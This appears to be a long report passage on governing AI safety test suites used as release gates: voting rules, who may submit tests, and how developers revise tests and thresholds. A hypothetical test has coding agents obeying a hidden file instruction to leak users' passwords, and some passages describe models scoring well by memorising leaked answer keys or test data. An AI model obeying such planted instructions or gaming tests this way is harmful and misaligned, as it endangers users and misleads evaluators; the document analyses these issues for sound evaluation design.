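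More runs give a more precise score, but the number needed rises quickly as the difference to be detected shrinks. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites Bjarnason and colleagues' estimate that detecting a difference of two percentage points takes about 9 runs, while detecting one point takes about 36. An outside evaluator with a few days' access may be unable to run a long test 36 times, so a developer that controls the access also controls how sure the evaluator can be.

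### Four rules for combining results

The rule that combines the results determines which people can stop a release without anyone else's agreement.

| Rule | Who can block alone | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Any failure blocks | The author or scorer of any test | False blocks multiply as the suite grows |
| k failures block | Anyone who controls k tests | Related failures count as separate evidence |
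| Weighted score | Whoever sets the weights or threshold, and the author of a heavily weighted test | Good results elsewhere can hide one grave failure |
| Advisory results, human decision | The decision-maker | The decision-maker can ignore every test |

Requiring k failures to block a release allows for some failures by chance. A sound model facing 200 independent tests, each with a 1% chance of wrongly failing it, will fail two on average. If the gate blocks at the fifth failure, 94.8% of sound models pass.

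But an author who submits five tests of the same disputed behaviour regains the veto, since a model that fails one will probably fail the others. Even three tests that the model is certain to fail would block it 59% of the time, because two chance failures among the other 197 make up the five. The gate could count failures by hazard or by author instead of by test, although a shared technical fault can still cut across those groups. The rule also releases a model with a grave fault that only one or two tests can detect. (Limits on who may submit tests would help, and the next section takes them up.)

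A weighted score varies less between runs than the individual checks behind it. *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, reports five runs of one model under the same setup. Half of the benchmark's 32 pass/fail checks changed result between runs, but the overall score stayed close to 67 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 0.94.

Averaging test scores reduces noise, but it can also hide a catastrophic failure. If ten hazards have equal weight and the threshold is 90%, a model can score full marks on nine, zero on biological weapons, and pass. For a zero on biology to block an otherwise perfect model, biology must carry more than 10% of the weight. At most nine tests can each carry that much, so whoever assigns the weights has at most nine such vetoes to give out. A test needs less weight to block a model that has lost points elsewhere, so a test author's power depends on how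 well the model does on the other tests. For example, if a model would score 93% with full marks on a given test, a zero on that test blocks it if the test is worth more than three points.

When test results are advisory, the veto belongs to the person who decides on the release rather than to every test author. That person can recognise that five failures share one cause, or that one failure outweighs 199 passes, neither of which a simple count would show. They can also explain away a commercially inconvenient result. False alarms remain a problem, because a decision-maker who sees two spurious failures for every sound model will learn to discount the next failure.

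### The price of requiring everyone's agreement

James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock analysed a choice like this in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), a work on the economics of constitutions. Their chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* imagines a person deciding in advance how many members of a group must agree before the group acts. The person faces two kinds of cost:

- External costs are the harms that other people's decisions impose on this person. They fall as more members must agree, and reach zero under unanimity, because the person can then refuse anything harmful.
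- Decision-making costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement. They rise as more members must agree, and rise steeply near unanimity, when each member has "a monopoly of an essential resource", namely consent, and can hold out for a better deal.

The best rule minimises the sum of the two. Buchanan and Tullock find nothing special about a simple majority and expect a sensible person to want different rules for different kinds of decision.

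If a model must pass every test before release, releasing it resembles a decision that requires unanimity among the test authors. Any author can hold out, perhaps for money, credit or changes that have little to do with the test. Blocking the model resembles the opposite extreme, which Buchanan and Tullock call the "any person" rule, because one author is enough to do it. In their example, any resident of a town can order road repairs that all the taxpayers fund. Residents order too many repairs because each gets the full benefit of a mended street but pays only a share of the bill. A test author who blocks a release likewise bears little of the loss, which falls on the developer and its users. This suggests that the rule will produce too many blocks.

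Which comparison fits better depends on which mistake does more harm to outsiders. Buchanan and Tullock favour near-unanimity when a collective decision could do a person severe damage. Their example is a city that needs consent from nearly all the neighbours before it rezones a piece of land. Releasing a model that could help someone make a pathogen could do similarly severe damage, unlike releasing one that formats tables badly. At the other end, a single decision-maker can reach any decision with the least time and effort, as their later chapter *The Costs of Decision-Making* observes, but can harm everybody else. Advisory testing likewise makes release decisions easier to reach but can leave outsiders exposed to harm.

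The comparison with unanimous voting has two limits. Unanimity protects everyone only because everyone has a vote, but most of the people a model could harm have not written a test, so a model can pass the whole suite and still injure them. Buchanan and Tullock also assume that people choose the rules without knowing which side of later disputes they will be on, whereas AI developers know they will be the ones asking for release.

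### When one test should be enough

A simple calculation shows when a single failure justifies a block. Let p be the probability that a model which failed the test really has the fault, H the harm from releasing a faulty model and B the cost of blocking a sound one. Blocking is the better choice when:

p × H > (1 − p) × B

Suppose one model in a hundred has the fault, and the test catches 90% of those but wrongly fails 1% of sound models. Out of 10,000 models, it would fail 90 faulty ones and 99 sound ones, so about 48% of the models it fails would be faulty. Blocking a model that fails is then worthwhile if releasing a faulty model would do more than 1.1 times as much harm as blocking a sound one. If the test wrongly fails 10% of sound models, only about 8% of the models it fails would be faulty, and releasing a faulty model would have to do more than 11 times as much harm. Even this worse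 test could justify a veto over a hazard that might kill thousands of people, if a false block means a few weeks' delay. Failing it would be a poor reason to stop a release over a fault that does about as much harm as the delay.

The argument's weakness is that nobody can measure H for a catastrophe that has never happened, and a large enough guess would justify a veto for any test, however bad. To hold a veto, a test should therefore have to meet a minimum standard of reliability as well as address a serious subject. Caban proposes that, for scores that decide deployment, graders should reach at least 0.80 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is a reasonable requirement, though graders can still agree on a wrong score.

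A veto is also easier to justify if it is temporary. Stopping a release until someone repeats the test under different conditions keeps B small. Waiting makes the most sense before releasing a model's weights, because that can't be undone.

Pollanen recommends making each mandatory requirement a separate check that the model must pass, and applying a more tolerant rule to the rest. Keeping the mandatory group small prevents many of the false blocks that accumulate as tests are added. Five independent blocking tests with 1% error rates would release 95.1% of sound models, just meeting the 5% limit on false blocks, which 200 such tests would far exceed. Test authors will want their own hazards covered by the mandatory group, so choosing its tests may confer more power than writing them.

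## Who may add a test, and how bad tests are kept out

If failing any test in the mandatory group blocks a release, admitting a test to that group gives its author a veto. Letting everyone add tests would offer that veto to anybody who can write a prompt, while closing submissions would leave the developer, or a few people it trusts, to decide which dangers count. A policy between these two needs a way to recognise bad submissions.

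### Four kinds of bad test

| Kind | Example | What a reviewer would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Careless | The answer key marks a correct refusal as a failure | Sound models fail the same item, and the author can't explain why |
| Trivial | A model fails if it gets the date of a minor battle wrong | The test works, but nobody can say who would be hurt |
| Self-serving | A company tests only the kind of jailbreak that a rival's model resists badly | The fault is real, but the author's own model passes everything and no other models appear in the results |
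| Hostile | The scorer accepts only one wording of a refusal, which the rival's model never uses | The rival's model refuses every request and fails anyway |

It is safer to judge a test by its faults than by its author's motives, which reviewers can't see. An impossible question looks the same whether its author mistyped the answer or meant to block a competitor. Self-serving tests are the hardest to handle because the danger they test for may be real. Competitors have the skill and the incentive to find faults in each other's models, and Amazon's motives had no bearing on whether its finding about Fable 5 was true.

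### How open collections choose tests

Several organisations already accept AI tests from outsiders. None of their published rules makes a model's release depend on the results, so contributors have had little reason to submit bad tests on purpose, though they could still do so through carelessness.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of very hard academic questions, gives the fullest numbers. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed, attracted by co-authorship and a $500,000 prize pool. The organisers first put each question to several leading AI models and generally dropped it if the models could answer. This automatic check removed about four fifths of the over 70,000 logged attempts, leaving about 13,000 for human reviewers with graduate degrees. One to three reviewers helped to improve each question, and then organisers or trained experts approved the best.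 They published 2,500 questions, about one for every 28 attempts, and kept a private set back.

A release gate can't copy that check. A benchmark of progress needs questions that today's models fail, but a gate made only of such questions would stop every model. This filtering also biases the suite against the models used to filter, even if nobody rigs a question. *FrontierScience* (2026), a set of expert-level science tasks, discarded some tasks that OpenAI's internal models had solved, and therefore expects the benchmark to be biased against those models. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), a mathematics benchmark, used a milder rule that let a question proceed if no more than three of five models solved it.

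OpenAI has taken tests from the public through a GitHub collection called OpenAI Evals. For a limited time it gave people who contributed good tests access to GPT-4, and it warned that it would ignore spam. At one point it refused tests that came with their own code. OpenAI's staff looked at the contributions when considering improvements to upcoming models, so the company decided both which tests to admit and what to do about the results. Contributors also had to let OpenAI use their data to improve its products, which would make their tests useless as held-out tests.

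The UK AI Security Institute's open collection, Inspect Evals, began in May 2024 as a set of examples and grew to more than 120 evaluations. According to Inspect Evals' *About the Register*, the maintainers then concluded that checking every submission thoroughly caused too much friction, and on May 8, 2026 they stopped accepting code. Contributors now keep a test in their own public repository and submit a short file that points to it.

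Under the new rules, Inspect Evals blocks tests that are broken, duplicated or unsafe to run. Automatic checks confirm, for instance, that the repository exists and that no request adds more than ten entries. Anthropic's model Claude then checks that the test matches its description and doesn't steal passwords or mine cryptocurrency. A human maintainer can override Claude's objections, and a contributor can appeal. The guidelines on test validity and sound scoring are now optional, and users judge quality for themselves.

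That is reasonable for a public list but far too loose for a release gate. Having Claude check submissions to a gate would also give one developer's model a say in which tests its maker and its rivals face. Black, Arbeid and colleagues' *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard* sets out the institute's separate minimum requirements for the tests of autonomous AI that it adds to its own suite. A gate could similarly list almost any test but let only a few block a release.

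Weval, a platform from the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project, is for experts outside the AI industry. The project's *Why You Should Care About AI Evaluations* gives doctors and teachers as examples. Contributors propose a test on GitHub, and a maintainer reviews it. The test should concern a possible public harm, such as bad advice in a mental health crisis. The maintainers strongly encourage contributors to base each scoring point on an authoritative source, such as a law or a human rights charter.

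The model-sharing site Hugging Face opened its own system in February 2026 (*Community Evals*, 2026). The company decides which benchmarks get an official leaderboard, and the last step in the instructions is to "get in touch". Gong did so for a CT-scan benchmark in *Add haifan-gong/CTGroundBench to the Benchmark allow-list*. Another forum user could find no documented route for such requests but traced three earlier ones that had succeeded.

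Once a benchmark is on the list, anyone can submit a model's score. But Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results* explains that a model's author can remove a disputed community-submitted score, and a benchmark's owner can hide a model from the leaderboard. Under a release gate, a developer could therefore remove its own model's failing scores.

MLCommons, an industry consortium, relies more on a broad membership. Its safety benchmark paper, *AILuminate* (2025), lists staff of Meta, Google DeepMind and NVIDIA as authors, along with university researchers and the European Commission's AI Office. With so many rivals involved, one company would struggle to add a test aimed at another. But the companies would find it easier to agree not to test for a fault that all their models share.

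### What a flood of submissions costs

AI tools have made it easy to write something that looks like a serious finding. In 2019, the curl project, which maintains a widely used program for transferring data, began paying for reports of security flaws. By July 2025 it had found 81 genuine flaws this way and paid out over $90,000, according to curl's lead maintainer, Stenberg (2025), in *Death by a thousand slops*. But about 20% of that year's reports were AI-written junk, and only about 5% had proved to describe genuine flaws.

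Stenberg tried several defences. According to LWN, he asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but this worked for only three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. He also banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. In January 2026 seven reports arrived within 16 hours, and ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped* notes that none described a concrete vulnerability. Curl ended the payments that month.

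The quality of the reports then improved, but the workload increased. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *Daniel's week* that curl received seven reports in one April week, of which one proved accurate. daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, a summary of another of his posts, puts the share of confirmed vulnerabilities at 15–16%. By May the team was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and Willison (2026) quotes Stenberg calling the quality "way higher than ever before".

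With two reports a week and a 5% success rate, curl would learn of a real flaw about every ten weeks, compared with about one a week if it received seven reports and 15% were valid. The reports had become far more valuable but were still overwhelming the people who had to read them. Filtering out only nonsense doesn't solve this problem, because a long, plausible report may take more work to reject than an obviously silly one.

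The preprint server arXiv now limits each person to two submissions a month. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) announced the limit as a stopgap, starting October 1. arXiv received 40,363 papers in September 2026, almost twice as many as two years earlier, and they generated nearly 9,000 support tickets. While the limit is in place, arXiv plans to improve its moderation tools and work out good practice for authors who use AI.

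### Filters, and whom they shut out

Reviewers can catch most careless tests by asking for enough evidence to repeat the result: the items, the scoring code, the exact model version and a full log of the runs. This also exposes invented results. But authors shouldn't publish a test about building a biological weapon. Phan and colleagues avoided this problem by banning questions about weapons of mass destruction. A safety gate can't ban those questions, so its reviewers need a way to examine dangerous material in confidence. Requiring evidence also shuts out people who saw a fault once but lack the money or access to reproduce it. The gate's own staff could rerun the test for them.

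Requiring a test's author to state who would be hurt, how, and how badly tends to filter out trivial tests. The author should also show that the model adds to what attackers can already do, which is the first axis of the draft severity score for jailbreaks. Weval's preference for authoritative sources makes it harder to pass off a personal opinion as a safety standard, but it also favours harms that officials have already recognised. A new kind of AI failure may appear years before any law mentions it, so a gate should accept a plausible chain of events leading to harm in place of a citation.

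A rule that a reference model must pass each new test guards against impossible tests. If no existing model can pass, either the test is broken or every model is dangerous, and someone has to find out which. The reference model must also be useful, since a model that refuses all requests will pass any test of refusals. Tests of dangerous capabilities need the opposite check: a model known to have the capability should fail. A weak model can't serve as the reference for these tests because any weak model passes them.

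A hostile author could still supply a reference model that passes for irrelevant reasons, such as the wording of its refusals. Using references from several developers makes that harder. The filter can also exclude a test that reveals the most alarming finding, a real hazard that no current model handles safely. Such a test belongs in the suite, at least as an advisory test.

Independent reviewers catch ambiguous questions and wrong answers that automatic checks overlook. *FrontierScience* required at least one independent review for short-answer problems and at least two for open-ended research tasks, where the scoring was less precise. Experts then cut over 700 questions to a published set of 160. Reviewing takes experts a lot of time, and in a small field the only qualified reviewers may be the test author's friends or competitors. Authors from obscure specialities will wait longest for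 a reviewer, or get one who doesn't understand the test.

Asking authors to declare their interests won't remove a self-serving test, but it helps reviewers decide what to check. If an author's employer sells a competing model, reviewers can run the test on that model and several others. Curl's experience suggests that declarations fail when people can lie easily and without penalty. An author's employer is easier to check than their use of AI, and Phan and colleagues required each contributor's name and institution. This requirement shuts out people who can't safely give their names, such as an employee reporting a fault in their own company's model. A trusted intermediary could check such a person's identity and keep it private.

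A deposit, which the author loses if the test turns out to be broken, would discourage people from submitting dozens of tests and hoping that one gets through. Curl's figures give a rough idea of the size. It paid about $1,100 per genuine flaw, so a report with a 5% chance of success was worth about $55 to its sender. The deposit D that would reduce the expected gain to zero satisfies:

0.05 × $1,100 = 0.95 × D

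That makes D about $58. Since AI-written junk had much worse odds than the average report, an even smaller deposit might have kept most of it away. But $58 would not deter a company that could delay a rival's flagship model, and a deposit large enough to deter that company would exclude every student and most nonprofits. Deposits therefore protect against floods of junk but not against sabotage. Submitters should get their deposits back whenever their tests work as described, even if the reviewers decide not to use them.

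Caps limit the number of tests from each author and are a popular answer to AI-written work. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) found that 12 of 44 documents on the future of code contributions favoured restricting who may submit. GitHub, for example, lets projects cap the number of open requests from outsiders and exempt trusted contributors. Whoever keeps the list of exemptions has a good deal of power over what gets admitted.

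arXiv's cap applies to the submitter and not to every author, so large groups can take turns submitting, as the blogger telescoper (2026) expects them to. A release gate should count by organisation and count near-copies together. Otherwise, even under a rule that requires several failures, one author could regain a veto by submitting enough related tests. Caps do the most harm to prolific authors with good work. Avasthi (2026), a critic of arXiv's policy, complains that even rejected papers use up the allowance, and that the number of volunteer moderators now determines how much science gets through. A cap on tests would likewise hold back a specialist evaluator with twenty sound tests and an allowance of two.

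### OpenStack's votes that cannot block

Every filter so far works before admission. Reviewers can also admit a test on trial, report its results and let it stop nothing until it has a record. OpenStack, an open-source project for running cloud services, has used this approach with outside testers for years. Its software has to work with many companies' equipment, which the project can't always test in its own facilities. So those companies run their own automatic tests on each proposed change to the code. OpenStack's *Third Party Testing* sets out how they gain rights:

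1. The company asks the project for permission to comment on proposed changes.
2. Its system posts results as comments, with logs that anyone can read without logging in. It can practise voting in a sandbox, where the votes don't affect real work.
3. Once the system has a stable record, the company applies for voting rights on a public mailing list, and the project's members decide.
4. The system may then vote +1 or −1 on a change.

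Even then, a −1 doesn't block anything. Only OpenStack's own test system can cast the +2 or −2 that counts at the gate, so outsiders who earn more influence still don't get a veto.

Neutron, OpenStack's networking component, was stricter. An older guide, *Neutron Third-party CI*, required a month of reliable results before a system could vote. It also urged companies not to cast −1 votes, because false alarms had made people distrust failures reported by outside systems to the point of "ignoring them all". If a system became unreliable and its owner didn't reply within two days, Neutron's lead removed the system's vote. OpenStack's rules also allow a system to cast +1 votes automatically while a person confirms each −1.

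AI evaluation could borrow most of this, including the removal of rights, but a month might not be long enough, because OpenStack's testers get a new trial with every proposed change and AI developers release far fewer models. If a new test correctly passes ten out of ten sound models, the true rate at which it wrongly fails sound models could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 correct passes in a row. Evaluators could reach that number faster by including older models and intermediate versions, although closely related models will tend to make the same errors.

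Trials are also weak against a patient saboteur, who can behave well until the vote matters. They delay good tests too. If someone discovers a serious new hazard a week before a release, a test for it will still be advisory when the decision is made, though the decision-maker would see the result and could hold the model back because of it.

### One submission, start to finish

In a hypothetical case, two companies, Northgate and Calder, sell AI agents that write code. A month before Calder's next release, Northgate submits a test of 60 tasks and asks that any model that fails it be blocked from release. In each task, a file contains a hidden instruction to send the user's password to an outside address. A model that leaks the password even once fails the test. Northgate's agent passes all 60 tasks, while Calder's current agent leaks the password in nine.

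The reviewers ask for the code and logs and rerun everything. They find that in three of the nine cases, Calder's agent had only written the password to the user's own private log, which the scorer wrongly counted as a leak. The scoring error may be due to carelessness or something worse, but either way they fix the scorer.

The stated harm, theft of customers' passwords, is serious, but two of the remaining six leaks involve a dummy password copied from a manual, which a thief could not use. The reviewers delete those two tasks, leaving 58 tasks and four leaks.

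They then run agents from three other developers, which leak in two, five and seven tasks. Northgate's threshold would therefore block every agent they tested except Northgate's own.

Northgate has declared that it competes with Calder. The reviewers don't reject the test for that reason, but they ask a university group with no ties to either company to write 58 more tasks of the same kind. On the new tasks, Northgate's agent leaks in five and Calder's in four. Northgate's perfect score apparently came from choosing tasks its agent could handle, or from training the agent on them.

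Northgate had also sent in three slight variations of the test, which the reviewers count as part of the same submission when applying the cap. They refund the deposit because the corrected test works.

The reviewers refuse to make the university's version a blocking test. They admit it as an advisory test for six months, with its items kept secret. To become blocking after that, it will need a threshold that at least one useful agent can meet, and people with no stake in the result must set it. In the meantime, Calder may release an agent that still leaks passwords in a few of the tasks. If attackers find the same weakness, the reviewers' decision to protect Calder from an unfair test will have harmed its customers.

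## Who may change a test once releases depend on it

Before Northgate's password test could block a release, the reviewers had repaired its scorer, deleted two tasks, commissioned new ones and thrown out its threshold. Once a test can stop a release, repairs like these can decide whether a company's product goes on sale, so the right to make them gives nearly as much power as the right to write the test.

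### Thirty wrong answers

Suppose a release gate includes 500 questions on safety advice, such as which household chemicals are dangerous to mix, and a model must score 95% to pass. The answer key is wrong on 30 of them. A model that answers every question correctly scores 470 out of 500, or 94%, so the gate blocks it. Its developer can't fix this through training, unless it trains the model to give wrong answers that match the key.

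A second developer's model has memorised a leaked copy of the key and scores 100%. When the maintainers correct the 30 answers, the accurate model scores 100% and passes, while the one that memorised the old key drops to 94% and fails.

Errors in the answer key have the opposite effect in a test of dangerous knowledge. If a model failed by scoring 95% or higher on 500 questions about pathogens, and the key was wrong on 30 of them, a model that knew every correct answer would score 94% and be released. The developer would have little reason to look for the errors.

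Tests also wear out. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, express how well a question separates the leading models from one another as:

d = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

Here θ is the question's difficulty, c is the capability of the best models, and z rises from 0 to 1 as developers or their models become more familiar with the question. The function φ peaks when difficulty matches capability. A question loses value when models become too capable for it or when it leaks, and at z = 1 it is worthless regardless of its difficulty. Replacing it also gets more expensive as models improve, because fewer people can write a hard enough question.

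The formula is about ranking models, which isn't quite what a release gate does. If every model scores 100% on a test of whether they refuse to help poisoners, the test can't rank them, but it would still catch the next model that fails. OpenAI, for instance, retests new models against jailbreaks found in earlier rounds. High scores are therefore a good reason to retire a capability test, but not a safeguard test unless its items have leaked.

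### Six deletions

With the key to the 500 questions corrected, a model gets 470 right and fails. The maintainer looks through the 30 it got wrong, decides that six are ambiguous and deletes them. The model now has 470 out of 494, or 95.1%, and passes.

The maintainer can also block a model that gets 478 questions right. Replacing four questions it answers correctly with four harder ones it gets wrong lowers its score to 474, or 94.8%. Raising the threshold to 96% would also block it, without changing any questions.

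All three changes have a plausible explanation, which may be true: the questions were ambiguous, the old ones were too easy, or models in general have improved. But the maintainer knew the result before choosing which questions to examine. Most long tests contain some ambiguous questions, so anyone who searches 30 failures for six of them has a good chance of finding them. A fair review would cover all 500 questions, or a random sample, and the reviewers wouldn't know which ones the model had failed.

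### Two benchmarks that needed correcting

MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects whose scores developers long quoted as a measure of general knowledge. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) checked a large sample of the questions by hand, tracing them to their original sources where possible, and estimated that about 6.5% of all MMLU questions contain an error. It found errors in 57% of the virology questions it examined, a subject that would matter a great deal in a safety test for releases.

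The researchers labelled the errors by type but did not replace the official answers with their annotators' suggestions. Even with the labels, they found it difficult to correct the errors automatically. They published the checked questions as a separate set, MMLU-Redux, so anyone quoting a score could choose between the original test and the checked one.

SWE-bench was repaired and later retired. The original benchmark, from 2023, gives a model a bug report and the code from a real open-source project, then runs hidden tests on its fix. Some of those tests rejected correct fixes. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, with three engineers on each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reported that GPT-4o scored 33.2% on the new set, up from 16% on the original. At the time, OpenAI defined "Medium" risk from autonomous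 models partly by their ability to complete such tasks, so the faulty version had been understating a capability that the company was supposed to be watching.

Eighteen months later OpenAI gave up on the new set too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in about 82 of them (59.4%). In one, the hidden tests required a function with a specific name that was not in the bug report.

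GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible as described, and in one case its reasoning included details from the project's later release notes. Every leading model OpenAI checked, including ones from Anthropic and Google, had seen part of the test in training and could reproduce the official fix or the exact wording of some problems.

OpenAI had audited only problems that its own model struggled with. The audit could reveal tests that rejected good code, but it was unlikely to reveal tests that accepted bad code, which would mostly be among the other 362 problems. If OpenAI had only repaired the 82 faulty problems, scores would almost certainly have risen. Instead, it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro. That was the better choice given the leaks, although a company that competes on a benchmark has a conflict of interest in deciding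 when to retire it.

Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page labels the benchmark "Flawed", but Epoch still uses it, and significantly upgraded its software for running it in the same month that OpenAI dropped it. It runs only the 484 of the 500 problems that it has validated on its own equipment. A model that solves 400 of those scores 82.6%, but scores 80% on the full set if it fails the other 16. That model would pass or fail a release rule requiring 82% "on SWE-bench Verified" depending on which set of problems the evaluator used, so a rule has to name the exact version of the test and of the software that runs it.

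### When developers move their own thresholds

A developer can also keep the same tests but change the policy that determines what a result means. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rulebook for catastrophic risks, went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. Under the July version (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so the public may get no advance notice. Anthropic also keeps a log of changes.

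The first version of Anthropic's policy specified tests in advance. The company abandoned that in October 2024 and now has to use whatever evidence it has to argue that a model is safe. Its reasons were that fixed tests can miss new risks or be too strict, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. Both are fair points, but if no test is fixed, outsiders can't see when the company swaps one for another. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that it had already replaced the autonomy tasks named in its first policy without updating the policy, because it believed the new tasks were stronger.

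The biggest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). Anthropic had described the earlier version as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The new version separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic no longer promises to follow those recommendations if other developers don't. Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace.

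Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic wrote that it had needed assessments "more subjective than we would like" to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached one of its thresholds for automating AI research. The rewritten policy has no direct equivalent of that threshold. The nearest one is met only if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, or if automation roughly doubles the speed of AI progress. In July, Anthropic added that steady or slowing progress doesn't count, even if AI tools have made it dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. A model that had become hard to clear under the old threshold is therefore easy to clear now, although Anthropic still examines risk through a new, separate category for sabotage by misaligned models and through regular risk reports.

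The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, gave the rewrite a mixed review. Its *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* concludes that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't keep, and welcomes the risk reports, though they still rely largely on self-reporting. GovAI also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

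Several revisions came shortly before a release. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that the standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders in general. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard. Anthropic said the relevant dangers came mainly from many people using an unguarded model, not from an employee stealing one. On May 26, 2026, two weeks before releasing Claude Fable 5, Anthropic revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern".

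OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework on April 15, 2025, the day before it released o3. The new version dropped the "medium risk" ceiling and, as Fortune reported, let the company release a "high risk" model if it took appropriate steps to reduce the danger. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that as models improve, safety will increasingly depend on "having the right real-world safeguards in place".

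Critics disliked the content of OpenAI's revised Preparedness Framework more than its timing. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi objected that the framework covers only specific dangers that someone has already named and can measure. Another post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, praises the clearer structure but complains that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it never states how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work.

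Anthropic's two-week gap between revision and release is weak evidence of anything, because if a company releases a model every two months, a revision on a random date has a 23% chance of falling in the two weeks before a release. A one-day gap would happen by chance only about one time in sixty, but a company might well want to finish its paperwork before a launch. It would be far more informative to know whether the new model would have crossed the old threshold, which neither company addresses in its explanation of these changes.

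OpenAI handled a later case differently. On August 7, 2026, it determined that Astra might have reached the Critical level for hacking. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it promised to "evolve" its Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026) reported this as a rewrite in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. But OpenAI released Astra on September 3 under the existing framework and stated that the model had reached the Critical level. On September 28, OpenAI was still "working on a framework" for its new training safeguards, and the posts on its safety news page from October 7 to November 9 include no new Preparedness Framework.

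That order of events deserves some credit, because a rewrite in August could have moved the threshold so that Astra fell below it, and the public might never have learned how capable the model was by the old measure.

### Freezes, errata and expiry dates

Five procedures can make changes harder to abuse, though each creates a problem of its own.

| Procedure | What it guards against | What can go wrong |
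|---|---|---|
| Freeze: no changes between a set date and the release decision | Changes aimed at one model | A known error stays in force |
| Dual running: the model takes the old and new versions | Mistaking a harder test for a worse model | Testing takes longer, and the results may conflict |
| Published errata: a dated list of corrections with reasons | Quiet corrections | The list gives away secret questions |
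| Grandfathering: the old version still applies to models already submitted or released | Moving the threshold after a developer has met it | Developers rush to submit, and old models keep known faults |
| Expiry date: a test stops blocking unless someone renews it | Worn-out tests | A useful test lapses because nobody defends it |

Freezes are the most useful of these, because people must settle the rules before they know whom the rules will hurt. The freeze has to start before the maintainers see any of the new model's results. It should cover the questions, the threshold, the scoring software and the rule for combining results.

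Dual running works best if some older models take both versions too. If three older models and the new model all lose about four points, the new version is harder, and the maintainers should reconsider the threshold. If only the new model loses four points, it may have a fault that the old questions missed, or its developer may have trained it on those questions.

Correcting held-out tests is difficult because publishing a corrected answer reveals the question. Esposito and Zhang argue that a benchmark benefits from openness about procedure but is damaged by openness about individual questions. The maintainers could therefore publish the number of corrections, the reason for each, who asked for it and which past results it changed, but show the questions only to an independent reviewer. If a correction turns an earlier failure into a pass, they should tell the developer immediately, without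 waiting for an appeal.

Tests need to expire fairly soon. SWE-bench Verified lasted 18 months, and models took about as long to beat the human score on SuperGLUE, an older language benchmark that Esposito and Zhang discuss. A yearly review would have come in time for both. But an expiry date lets anyone who can delay a test's renewal quietly veto the test. For a grave hazard, the old test should continue to block releases until a replacement is ready, unless reviewers have found that it is broken.

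MLPerf, a family of speed tests for AI hardware and software run by MLCommons, combines several of these procedures. Companies enter results in rounds, each with a common deadline. After the deadline, entrants can inspect one another's submissions and raise objections before MLCommons publishes the results. The benchmarks change between rounds. In 2025, for example, MLCommons replaced a training test based on GPT-3 with one based on the newer Llama 3.1 405B.

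A release gate could copy this with a new version of the suite every three months. Suppose the maintainers freeze version 7 on December 1 and it takes effect on January 1. A model submitted in February is tested on version 7, whatever the maintainers are planning for April. If a rival objects in February that ten of the questions are too easy, the maintainers may agree, but they save the change for version 8, which they freeze on March 1. If someone shows instead that 30 answers are plainly wrong, the maintainers correct version 7 at once, rescore every model tested on it and publish the erratum.

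The comparison is limited because MLPerf relies on rivals to check each other's work, which does little about weaknesses they all share. A faulty MLPerf round also produces only a misleading speed ranking, whereas a faulty safety suite could let a dangerous model through for three months.

Procedures for changing a test do not restrain an owner who can rewrite the rules along with the tests, as Google can with Android's. The people who approve changes to a release test should have no model of their own waiting to be tested. This rules out most of the people who currently write the best tests, though they could still propose changes.

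### When to break a freeze

If a test suite has a new version every three months and a one-month freeze before each, a hazard discovered the day after a freeze begins would have no blocking test for four months. That delay is acceptable for a test of rude answers, for example, but too long if the hazard could kill people or if the developer is about to publish a model's weights.

An emergency test should require new evidence of a serious danger, and someone other than the person proposing the test should have reproduced the result. The test should apply to every comparable model, including those already on sale. It should lapse after a few weeks unless the usual reviewers adopt it, so that emergencies don't become a way to bypass them. The June directive against Fable 5 would have failed at least the requirement to cover comparable models, since GPT-5.5 stayed on sale.

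Emergencies justify making a release test stricter far more often than they justify loosening it. The main exception is loosening a test to correct a provable error. A competitor's release doesn't justify loosening a test, however urgently a developer wants to respond, because it is no evidence that the developer's own model is safe.

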